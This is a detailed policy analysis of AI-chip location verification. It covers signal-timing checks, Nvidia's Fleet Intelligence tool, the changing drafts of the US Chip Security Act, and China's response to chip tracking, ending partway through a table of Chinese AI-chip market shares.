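To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody could have prepared the reply in advance because the number is unpredictable. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal can travel at most 2,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip. The chip must therefore be within 1,000 km of the server.

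This figure is only a maximum. Busy networks and winding cable routes slow the reply, and the owner can delay it on purpose, but nobody can make it arrive faster than light. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds to reach Singapore might come from Beijing, or from the building next door over a bad connection. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) likewise describes the method as ruling out that a chip is further away than it should be. Regulators would have to require owners to produce fast replies from an approved place, and treat slow or missing replies as a reason to inspect.

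The precision needed depends on how close the approved place is to a prohibited one. Many Malaysian data centres are in Johor, just across the water from Singapore and about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest large part of China. A reply to a Singapore server within 20 milliseconds would rule out Hainan. A chip in Johor should normally reply in a few milliseconds, leaving ample room for congestion. A cautious regulator might set the limit at 13 milliseconds, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. Verifying a chip's location in Hanoi would be much harder because the city is about 140 km from the Chinese border. Even with a server in the city, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds. If the chip took 5 milliseconds to sign its reply, that delay alone would add 500 km to its possible distance from the server.

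Congestion is easier to deal with than a badly placed server. Congestion can only add delay, so the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. Using several servers also helps, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. But if the nearest server is 1,500 km away, the test cannot show that the chip is any closer than that, even over a perfect connection.

According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip for a system covering a million chips. The real cost might be lower, because a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 used servers from Google's cloud. Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute, because its signals do not reach into data centres and are easy to fake.

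### From an optional dashboard to a requirement

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature that customers could install as a software update. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the feature could identify the country in which a chip is operating. Country-level location is precise enough for most export rules, except near a border.

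Nvidia presented the product that month as a way to keep data centres running efficiently. Customers could choose to install it themselves, and it would only read data from the GPUs, not change their settings. Nvidia also repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This assurance was aimed partly at China's cybersecurity regulator, which had questioned the company about such features.

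Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the computers that host the GPUs. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays them on a dashboard. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. Customers add no hardware to meet the later requirement, although TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* calls it a "hardware installation". The agent runs on the host computer, which is the easiest of the four places to put a check and the most exposed to tampering by the owner.

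By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to sign up for Nvidia's location software to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Elsewhere the tool was still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

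Nvidia went further in its announcement of 30 November, saying it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It said the tool "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia said it would also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

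Nvidia made the announcement under heavy pressure, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing about chips that had reached China. Bloomberg described the new programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). At the hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

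Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. It is also unclear whether the requirement depends on a data centre's location or its owner's nationality. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes it as applying to some AI data centres outside the United States, while Nvidia's wording applies to non-American companies. An American company's data centre in Malaysia could be covered under the first description but not the second.

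### What each generation of chip can prove

Manufacturers normally put the secret key needed for attestation in the chip at the factory, so Fleet Intelligence is only as strong as the security features in the chips customers already own.

According to Nvidia, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The agent sends the result to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia creates for each firmware release and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs every day, or whenever the customer asks for it.

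| Generation | What the chip can prove | What Fleet Intelligence offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (such as the A100) | Little, because it predates Nvidia's main confidential-computing features | No support in the May 2026 release |
| Hopper (such as the H100) | Its identity, with a signature | Monitoring without attestation |
| Blackwell (such as the B200) | Its identity and the state of its firmware | Monitoring and attestation |
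| Vera Rubin, the newest | The same as Blackwell | Monitoring and attestation |

The location feature came first to Blackwell because that generation has better security and attestation functions. In December 2025 Nvidia was still exploring how to support Hopper and Ampere, according to TRT World. Five months later it had added monitoring for Hopper, but a dishonest operator could falsify unsigned readings.

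Hopper's hardware does not fully explain this gap, since the location demonstration that Transformer describes used H100s. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a page of technical documentation, specifies that the tool's attestation works on Blackwell and newer chips when they are not running in confidential-computing mode. Hopper may be able to attest only in that mode, which many owners avoid. If so, Nvidia could extend signed checks to Hopper owners who accept the mode, but not to every owner as it does on Blackwell.

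The older generations matter for smuggling. In a study cited by Tom's Hardware, the non-profit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs, including A100s and H100s, through regional smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence provides no signed evidence for either chip. These chips will matter less as they age, but until then the software works best on the newest chips, which smugglers have had the least time to move.

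Even on Blackwell, a successful attestation shows only that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, which would be equally true in Johor or Shanghai. To learn the chip's location, Nvidia also has to time a signed reply. In its May announcement, Nvidia explains the attestation but does not mention a timing test, and its dashboard groups computers into "compute zones" according to where the customer enrolled them. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location for audits. If auditors accept the compute zone without a timing test, they will be relying on the customer to report the location truthfully.

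### How many chips the tool covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold. Its cloud business alone runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren's claim that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. Her figure comes from a critic and covers only one country, but it suggests that the worldwide total is several million. The tool covers about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs if 5 million are in use, and about 1% if 10 million are.

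The share with signed evidence is probably smaller, because the 100,000 may include Hopper chips. Most of the operators also joined while the tool was voluntary, when a company hiding chips had good reason to stay out, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the tool detects smuggling. A more useful number would be the share of GPUs at foreign neoclouds that return a fast, signed reply every day, but Nvidia has not published it.

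The requirement should raise coverage among those companies, but C4ADS found that smugglers also buy through research initiatives and shell companies. A front company that claims to need servers for its own work is not a neocloud, so the announced rule would not apply to it.

### What happens when a chip goes silent

Fleet Intelligence could help in cases like the Malaysian one CNAS describes, in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. If the chips had been running the software, they would all have stopped reporting when the smuggler unplugged them. A few chips going offline would mean little, because GPUs fail and operators replace them. But losing 2,400 at once would be a clear warning, and it could arrive within a day instead of at the next inspection.

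Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia has no technical means of deactivating a chip after a warning that it is in a prohibited country. The new owner in China can also leave the agent uninstalled, and the chip will run normally. Jacobs thought the optional version unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to take part. Making it compulsory removes that choice only for the first owner.

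Nvidia can still refuse to sell a customer more chips, as it has already done with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation over suspected smuggling. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

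A refusal to sell is a serious penalty for an established cloud company that needs new chips every year, but it would do little to deter a shell company. The tamper-evident seals in the CNAS plan have the same weakness.

Megaspeed also shows why a regular check could be better than a visit. Some weeks before the hearing, Huang said Nvidia had studied all Megaspeed's deployments and counted every GPU. He told the Senate that recent media reports had raised new questions, which he wanted investigated thoroughly, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit. Daily signed replies would show whether they stayed there, if Nvidia or BIS received the data and acted on it.

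A chip's location does not show who is using it. If a Chinese developer rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the chips stay in their approved location and would pass the check. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on such remote access, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. Enforcing them depends on cloud companies checking their customers' identities, which Fleet Intelligence does not do.

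### What later hardware could reuse

The most reusable part may be the daily exchange between chips and a central service. If every covered GPU attested once a day, Nvidia's service would handle about 100,000 checks daily. Petrie's firmware licence would need only about 11,000 signatures a day for a million chips on 90-day licences, which would be within the range of what Nvidia already runs. His embedded off-switch would need about 230,000 signatures per second, compared with little more than one check per second for Nvidia's service.

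Location checks would also make a licence more effective. In the earlier example, inspectors took 180 days to notice a diversion, and a chip with a 90-day licence kept running for 225 days on average. If a daily check revealed the diversion after one day and the regulator stopped renewals immediately, the average would fall to 46 days. Shortening the licence to 30 days would reduce it much less. Nvidia's chips do not need a licence to run, so location checks would not bring them this benefit unless one were added.

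Enrolment and record-keeping would carry over too. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes tokens for enrolling new machines and inventory reports that customers can filter by location and download as CSV spreadsheets. A licensing authority would need similar records to know which chips it was approving. But anyone can edit a CSV file, so auditors should take the data directly from the attestation service or check the chips' signatures themselves.

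Nvidia owns that service, creates the reference values, checks the signatures and sells the chips. BIS can probably accept this for export enforcement, as long as it can test the results with its own inspections. A licensing scheme would need a regulator to hold the signing key, and a treaty would need a verifier that a rival government trusts, so neither could adopt Nvidia's arrangement unchanged. Other chip makers would have to build their own services or agree on a common format, which would be easier to adopt before auditors get used to Nvidia's reports.

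Some evidence suggests that buyers will accept the tool in return for chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a base in Malaysia. He said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approved. He also worried that the new export rules were slowing business with customers who had already passed background checks. One reseller's view is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the CNAS plan, in which companies accept security measures to gain access to a market.

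Nvidia may find it harder to keep customers' trust. Publishing the agent's code and making it read-only gave customers good reasons to accept the tool, and the requirement changes neither feature. But Nvidia described the tool as optional in December 2025 and made it compulsory for a group of foreign customers less than a year later, before any law required Nvidia to do so. Those customers might reasonably wonder how long Nvidia will keep its promise not to build kill switches.

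## The Chip Security Act and the licensing bill planned to follow it

The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have some form of location check before they could be exported. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill. The bill sets out a staged roadmap in which the Commerce Department would begin with existing methods and then study stronger ones. Over the next thirteen months, lawmakers made the first stage easier to satisfy and the second stage optional.

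### Status on 3 December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Huizenga (2025) had drafted an amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to add a version to the previous year's NDAA, but the Chip Security Act did not become law.

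The House passed its new NDAA on 22 July 2026, eight days after the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By November, a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and an executive at Megaspeed, the company under investigation for smuggling, had increased support for tighter controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers circulating revised wording that month, with support from both parties' House leaders.

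On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the final defence package. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that his was the last approval needed to attach the bills, and that they had changed very little.

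As of that day, negotiators had not released the final text but expected to within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Passage was likely, since Congress has passed an NDAA every year for half a century. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence package.

The best guide to the final wording is the version Huizenga filed on 28 June for this year's NDAA, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and bills, has the May 2025 text under the title *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025).

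### How the text changed

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | AI chips and computers in listed export-control categories | A similar list, but only products for data centres |
| What the check must show | Where the product is | Whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted proof | A mechanism fitted to the product that verifies its location | Inspections, company statements, signals from the chip, or another method Commerce accepts |
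| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports of missing chips | Compulsory | Commerce may require them |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive the requirements under certain conditions |

The change in which products are covered matters least. The June text leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and graphics cards sold for uses outside data centres. It covers anything "functionally equivalent" to a listed chip, so a manufacturer could not easily escape the rule by slightly changing a chip's design. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

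The list of accepted proof makes a much larger difference. It was already in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, two months after the bill's introduction. The list includes an inspection, in which someone visits the approved site and counts the chips. It also includes a statement from an American firm, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that the firm can account for all its chips. The bill calls this statement an "attestation", but it is unrelated to a chip's cryptographic attestation. The list also includes a signal method, which times a chip's replies to a trusted server.

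Company statements make sense for an American cloud provider that runs its own data centres abroad. The June text requires such a provider to keep secure control of the chips during operation, repair and disposal. Read literally, though, those conditions apply only to American companies and their subsidiaries. A foreign firm that Commerce had declared reliable could vouch for its chips without meeting the conditions, unless Commerce closed that gap through regulations.

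The change from verifying a location to ruling out illegal diversion also narrows the law. Under the May text, an exporter had to report credible information that chips had moved from Malaysia to Indonesia, or had passed to an unapproved user in Malaysia. The June text mainly covers chips reaching China and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus any countries that Commerce adds. A chip that Commerce allows a Chinese company to buy would pass, because it would be in China legally. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped.

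The newer reporting rule could be stricter than the older one in one respect. The May text required a report only when an exporter obtained credible information about diversion or tampering. The June text would let Commerce require one whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. In the Malaysian case, 2,400 chips that stopped replying would then be enough to trigger a report, even if the exporter didn't know where they were. But the final rule "may include" this duty under the June text, whereas the March 2026 committee text said it "includes" it, so Commerce could require location checks without requiring anyone to report a failed one.

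### The second stage became optional

The May text gave Commerce a year to study additional mechanisms. If Commerce found any appropriate, it had to require them within another two years. The June text keeps the study but drops that obligation, so Commerce could find a mechanism appropriate and still decide not to require it.

They also removed two subjects from the study: workload verification, which would check what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. These were the parts of the bill closest to the later stages of the CNAS and flexHEG roadmaps. Commerce could still examine them as "any other method" for preventing unauthorised use, but it would no longer have to. It would still have to study ways to stop owners from tampering with their chips.

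If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report on possible methods, until late September to propose regulations, and until the end of 2027 to impose the first requirement. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, so a requirement based on it might not arrive until the end of 2030. Under the May 2025 timetable, the first check would have been due by late June 2027 and any stronger mechanism by the end of 2029.

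Rehman (2026) criticises these delays in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and suspects that industry pressure caused them. She is a blogger with no legal training and offers no evidence for this, but she is right that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. The delay matters because the rule applies to chips only when they are exported or transferred, so it would not cover chips already abroad that stay with the same owner. If the stock of chips abroad doubled every ten months, a six-month delay would leave about 50% more chips outside the rule.

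Both versions also ask Commerce whether it could relax export controls for chips with the required mechanisms. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of "trusted trade"* argues that continuous, software-based checks would let companies prove they were exporting responsibly without slowing their business. Relaxing controls in return for better security is similar to the bargain CNAS proposed, but the bill asks only for recommendations, so a chip company that invested in security would have no promise of a larger market.

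### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade group, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated, Transformer reported. In March 2026 the SIA called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

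Foster says Nvidia told him something different. In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, he said that company representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so his account alone is limited evidence. It is also unclear from his account which method the representatives meant. If they meant inspecting data centres, few people would dispute that a company can do it.

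Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence, because less than three weeks after the interview it announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. That announcement and the earlier demonstration on the H100 make it hard to maintain that country-level tracking is technically impossible. It is still uncertain whether tracking works reliably at thousands of sites, some of whose owners want to defeat it.

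The cost estimates also favour the bill's supporters. Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to chip architecture take two to three years. But Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the chips already contain the key that location checks need. If so, a firmware update could be enough. IAPS researchers cited by Transformer estimate that the update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months to introduce.

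In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the signal method was the cheapest option in the bill, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considered it the hardest to evade. One reason for the low cost may be that the servers, which IAPS estimates would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, could check the chips every day. If an inspection cost $10,000, the same money would pay for 250 to 1,250 visits a year, or one to five visits every two years to each of 500 data centres.

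The signal method would not suit older chips that cannot sign their replies, or data centres with no outside connection. Under the June text, Commerce would also have to allow flexibility in countries whose laws restrict data transfers. Inspections would still be useful in those cases, and as an independent check on the signals.

Opponents also object on security grounds. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, compares the bill to the Clipper chip. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the Clipper chip's design in 1994, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The comparison is a good reason not to trust official assurances about an untested design. But unlike the Clipper chip's back door, a location reply reveals only a chip's identity and roughly how far away it is. Commerce could also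 replace a flawed location program more easily than a circuit.

Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that authorities and the media had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already has. That argument became harder to make in December, when Huang acknowledged to the Senate that smuggling had taken place. Nvidia's argument is also separate from the SIA's, since a company can reasonably claim that tracking isn't worth its cost while admitting that it could do it.

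### From finding a chip to stopping it

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. The Chip Security Act would help authorities detect when a chip had been diverted, but it would not let them deactivate it.

If a smuggler shipped the 2,400 Malaysian chips to China, location checks would reveal the loss, but the new owner could keep using the chips until investigators found them. If the chips needed an operating licence, the authorities could stop them without finding them, by refusing to renew it, provided the new owner could not bypass the licence check.

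The two could also work together if a regulator renewed a licence only after the chip had sent a fast, signed reply from its approved location. The chip's owner would then have a strong reason to keep the location check working, since a chip that did not reply would eventually stop running.

False failures would do more harm under licensing than under the Chip Security Act. Suppose a daily check on a million chips wrongly failed one chip in 10,000. Under the Act, companies would have 100 extra failures to investigate each day, and the June text allows them time to repair the fault. If each failure immediately blocked a licence, 100 working chips would stop every day. A licensing law would therefore need a grace period, spare licences or a quick appeal, all of which would also give smugglers more time.

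Foster's outline leaves most of the design open, including how long a licence would last, who would sign it and whether chips inside the United States would need one. If the law allowed a firmware check, licensing could start with something like Petrie's 2024 design. Licensing would probably have to wait for new chips if the law required protection against a well-funded owner with a laboratory.

Some of the work under the Chip Security Act would help either way. Commerce would have a legal definition of the chips to license, experience with failed checks, and perhaps a record of each exported chip's location and user, which both versions of the bill make optional. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with current enforcement and later with verifying a treaty. The record would be just as useful for licensing.

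The harder problem is that a licensing bill could damage trust. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not prevent a later Congress from requiring them, but supporters have used it to reassure critics, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that it does not want kill switches either. Nvidia would almost certainly call an operating licence a kill switch. If a licensing bill followed within a year or two, buyers who had accepted location checks because of that assurance would have reason to feel misled.

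Foster told MIT Technology Review that the Nvidia scandal had increased his colleagues' support for verifying where chips are. Democrats will also control both chambers from January 2027. But support for location checks may not extend to licences, and a bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In November Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, whose company firmly opposes kill switches.

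### How the law could lock in a weak method

The June text lets Commerce accept any method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted illegally. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, it could demand signals from a new Malaysian firm but accept statements from an established American one. If signals proved unreliable, it could change the regulations without a new law.

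This freedom also lets Commerce choose a weak method. A company that dislikes tracking could lobby for periodic inspections, which the law would permit. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. If visits were scheduled every six months, a smuggler who shipped the chips just after one would have nearly six months before the next. If inspectors came unannounced at random times, twice a year on average, the chance of a visit within 30 days would be about 15%. Random visits would be better than scheduled ones, but daily signals would reveal the loss much sooner.

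A numerical performance standard would rule out the weakest methods without prescribing a technology. Commerce could require any method to have a 95% chance of detecting, within 30 days, the loss of 100 chips from a site with 2,400. Daily signals or monthly inspections of about 70 randomly chosen chips could meet that standard, but a yearly visit could not. The phrase "significant confidence" allows such a standard but does not require one.

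The words "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" create another risk, because they tie the first requirement to techniques available when the president signs the law, up to a year before it takes effect. The phrase protects companies from having to invent something in a hurry. But if a much better method appeared in 2027, companies could argue that Commerce had to wait for the second stage before requiring it. Nvidia's software would already be in use by then, and could become the model for the regulations because it was there first.

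The second stage could correct this. Commerce would have to repeat its study annually for three years after the first. Each study would estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, and this estimate is probably the most useful safeguard in the bill. If that cost fell far below the profit from smuggling, Congress would have official evidence that the method was too weak. But under the assumed signing date, the last study would be due at the end of 2031, and Commerce would have no duty to continue afterwards. The May 2025 text also required Commerce to consider whether new mechanisms should replace required ones. The June text requires it to consider only "enhancements", which suggests adding to the existing method.

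A clause in the June text provides that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to a chip. This is sensible for the first stage, since a hardware requirement could delay everything by years, but it could be an obstacle in the second. Commerce might still have the discretion to require new circuits, because the clause only means that the law does not direct it to. A chip company would probably dispute that reading, and an official who wanted to avoid the argument could settle for another software update.

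The waiver protects against a different kind of lock-in, in which the United States keeps a rule that is driving customers to foreign suppliers. Opponents of chip tracking warn of this, citing American satellite exports after 1999. The June text requires Commerce to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if other export powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but they would let a future administration drop the first stage without having tried a better one.

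## China's response to chip tracking and the growth of its own chips

Opponents of the Chip Security Act warn that tracking will drive customers to foreign suppliers, and China is the best test of that warning so far. In July 2025, the Chinese cybersecurity regulator cited American tracking proposals when it challenged Nvidia over one of its chips. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped far fewer AI chips to China than a year earlier, while Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that designs its own AI chips, nearly doubled its shipments. But the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips long before anyone in Congress proposed tracking, and American export controls had already given Chinese companies a strong reason to want them.

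### Before the tracking proposals

In 2014 China set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking, and in 2015 its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, made chips a priority. During President Trump's first term, the United States limited China's access to advanced technology. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* argues that American policy spurred investment and innovation in Chinese semiconductors instead of constraining the country. From October 2022, American export controls covered the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, so Chinese companies that wanted a dependable supply had reason to look for domestic suppliers.

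China had also shut out an American chip company on security grounds. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began reviewing the memory maker Micron in March 2023 and ruled in May that the company had failed the review. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's chips, and private companies became wary of buying them. Nobody had proposed tracking Micron's memory chips, so China evidently does not need a tracking proposal to exclude a supplier.

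### The summons over the H20

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked its export and then allowed it again. In July, soon after the reversal, the White House instructed officials, in its AI Action Plan, to explore location verification for advanced chips. The same month, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign chips might contain back doors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones.

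On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting material. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported the CAC's statement, which said some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. The CAC also cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies had matured. The statement described no specific flaw in the H20.

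Under Chinese law a summons is not a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely fine at no more than 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. The more serious threat was a formal review like the one Micron faced, which could have stopped government agencies and state-owned companies from buying the H20.

The regulator treated tracking and remote shutdown as one problem, although a location check does not need a way to turn the chip off. Its suspicion of American tracking had some basis. Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China* cites a Reuters report of 13 August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, a commentary from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with trackers on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the servers. Investigators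 use such devices to catch smugglers. The devices are not a function of the chip, though that difference might not matter to a customer who found one in a new server.

Nvidia replied on the evening of the summons that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In a longer post, which also denied that the chips had kill switches, Nvidia argued that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one failure cannot compromise or shut down a whole system. It said a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure that the owner could not remove, and compared the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a customer's parking brake.

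This argument is good against a secret control or one that nobody can repair. It is weaker against a disclosed firmware licence that several parties must sign, since the owner would know about it and the manufacturer could correct its flaws. Nvidia also made an exception for optional software that the user controls, but this covered Fleet Intelligence only while its use was voluntary.

In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, called Nvidia's H20 chip unsafe, outdated and wasteful of energy. It said consumers "certainly have the option not to buy it", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. A Xinhua commentary warned that if American chips seem like "Trojan horses for surveillance, customers will look elsewhere." Beijing had effectively halted H20 sales by around the end of that month, according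 to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026).

### Limits on buying the H200

Beijing then required new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them (Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025)).

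In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which performs roughly six times better than the H20. Chinese companies ordered more than two million, but in January 2026 Chinese customs told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Officials gave no reason. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) attributes the policy mainly to protecting domestic chipmakers, and reports that officials also considered making every H200 buyer purchase a set proportion of Chinese chips. A narrower rule, reportedly based on security concerns, would keep the H200 out of the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies even if private firms could buy it.

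Beijing relaxed its position in July 2026, letting companies apply for limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, saw this as a way to ease a shortage of training chips while domestic makers caught up. The first deliveries arrived in August. However, each company had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

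By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). At the agreed price of $27,000 each, they were worth about $16 billion. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 H200s each. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, so Chinese buyers were not refusing all American chips.

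The United States then tightened its own limits. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries, and a day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). It complained about supply chains and the US-China trade truce, not back doors.

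### Who supplies China's AI chips

In an opinion article for Townhall, the former congressman Todd Tiahrt uses Huawei's growth to argue against the Chip Security Act and the two bills that accompany it. His figure, 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, comes from the market research firm IDC. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by Baptista and Pan, gives fuller results from the IDC report, which Reuters saw.

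| Maker | Shipments in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
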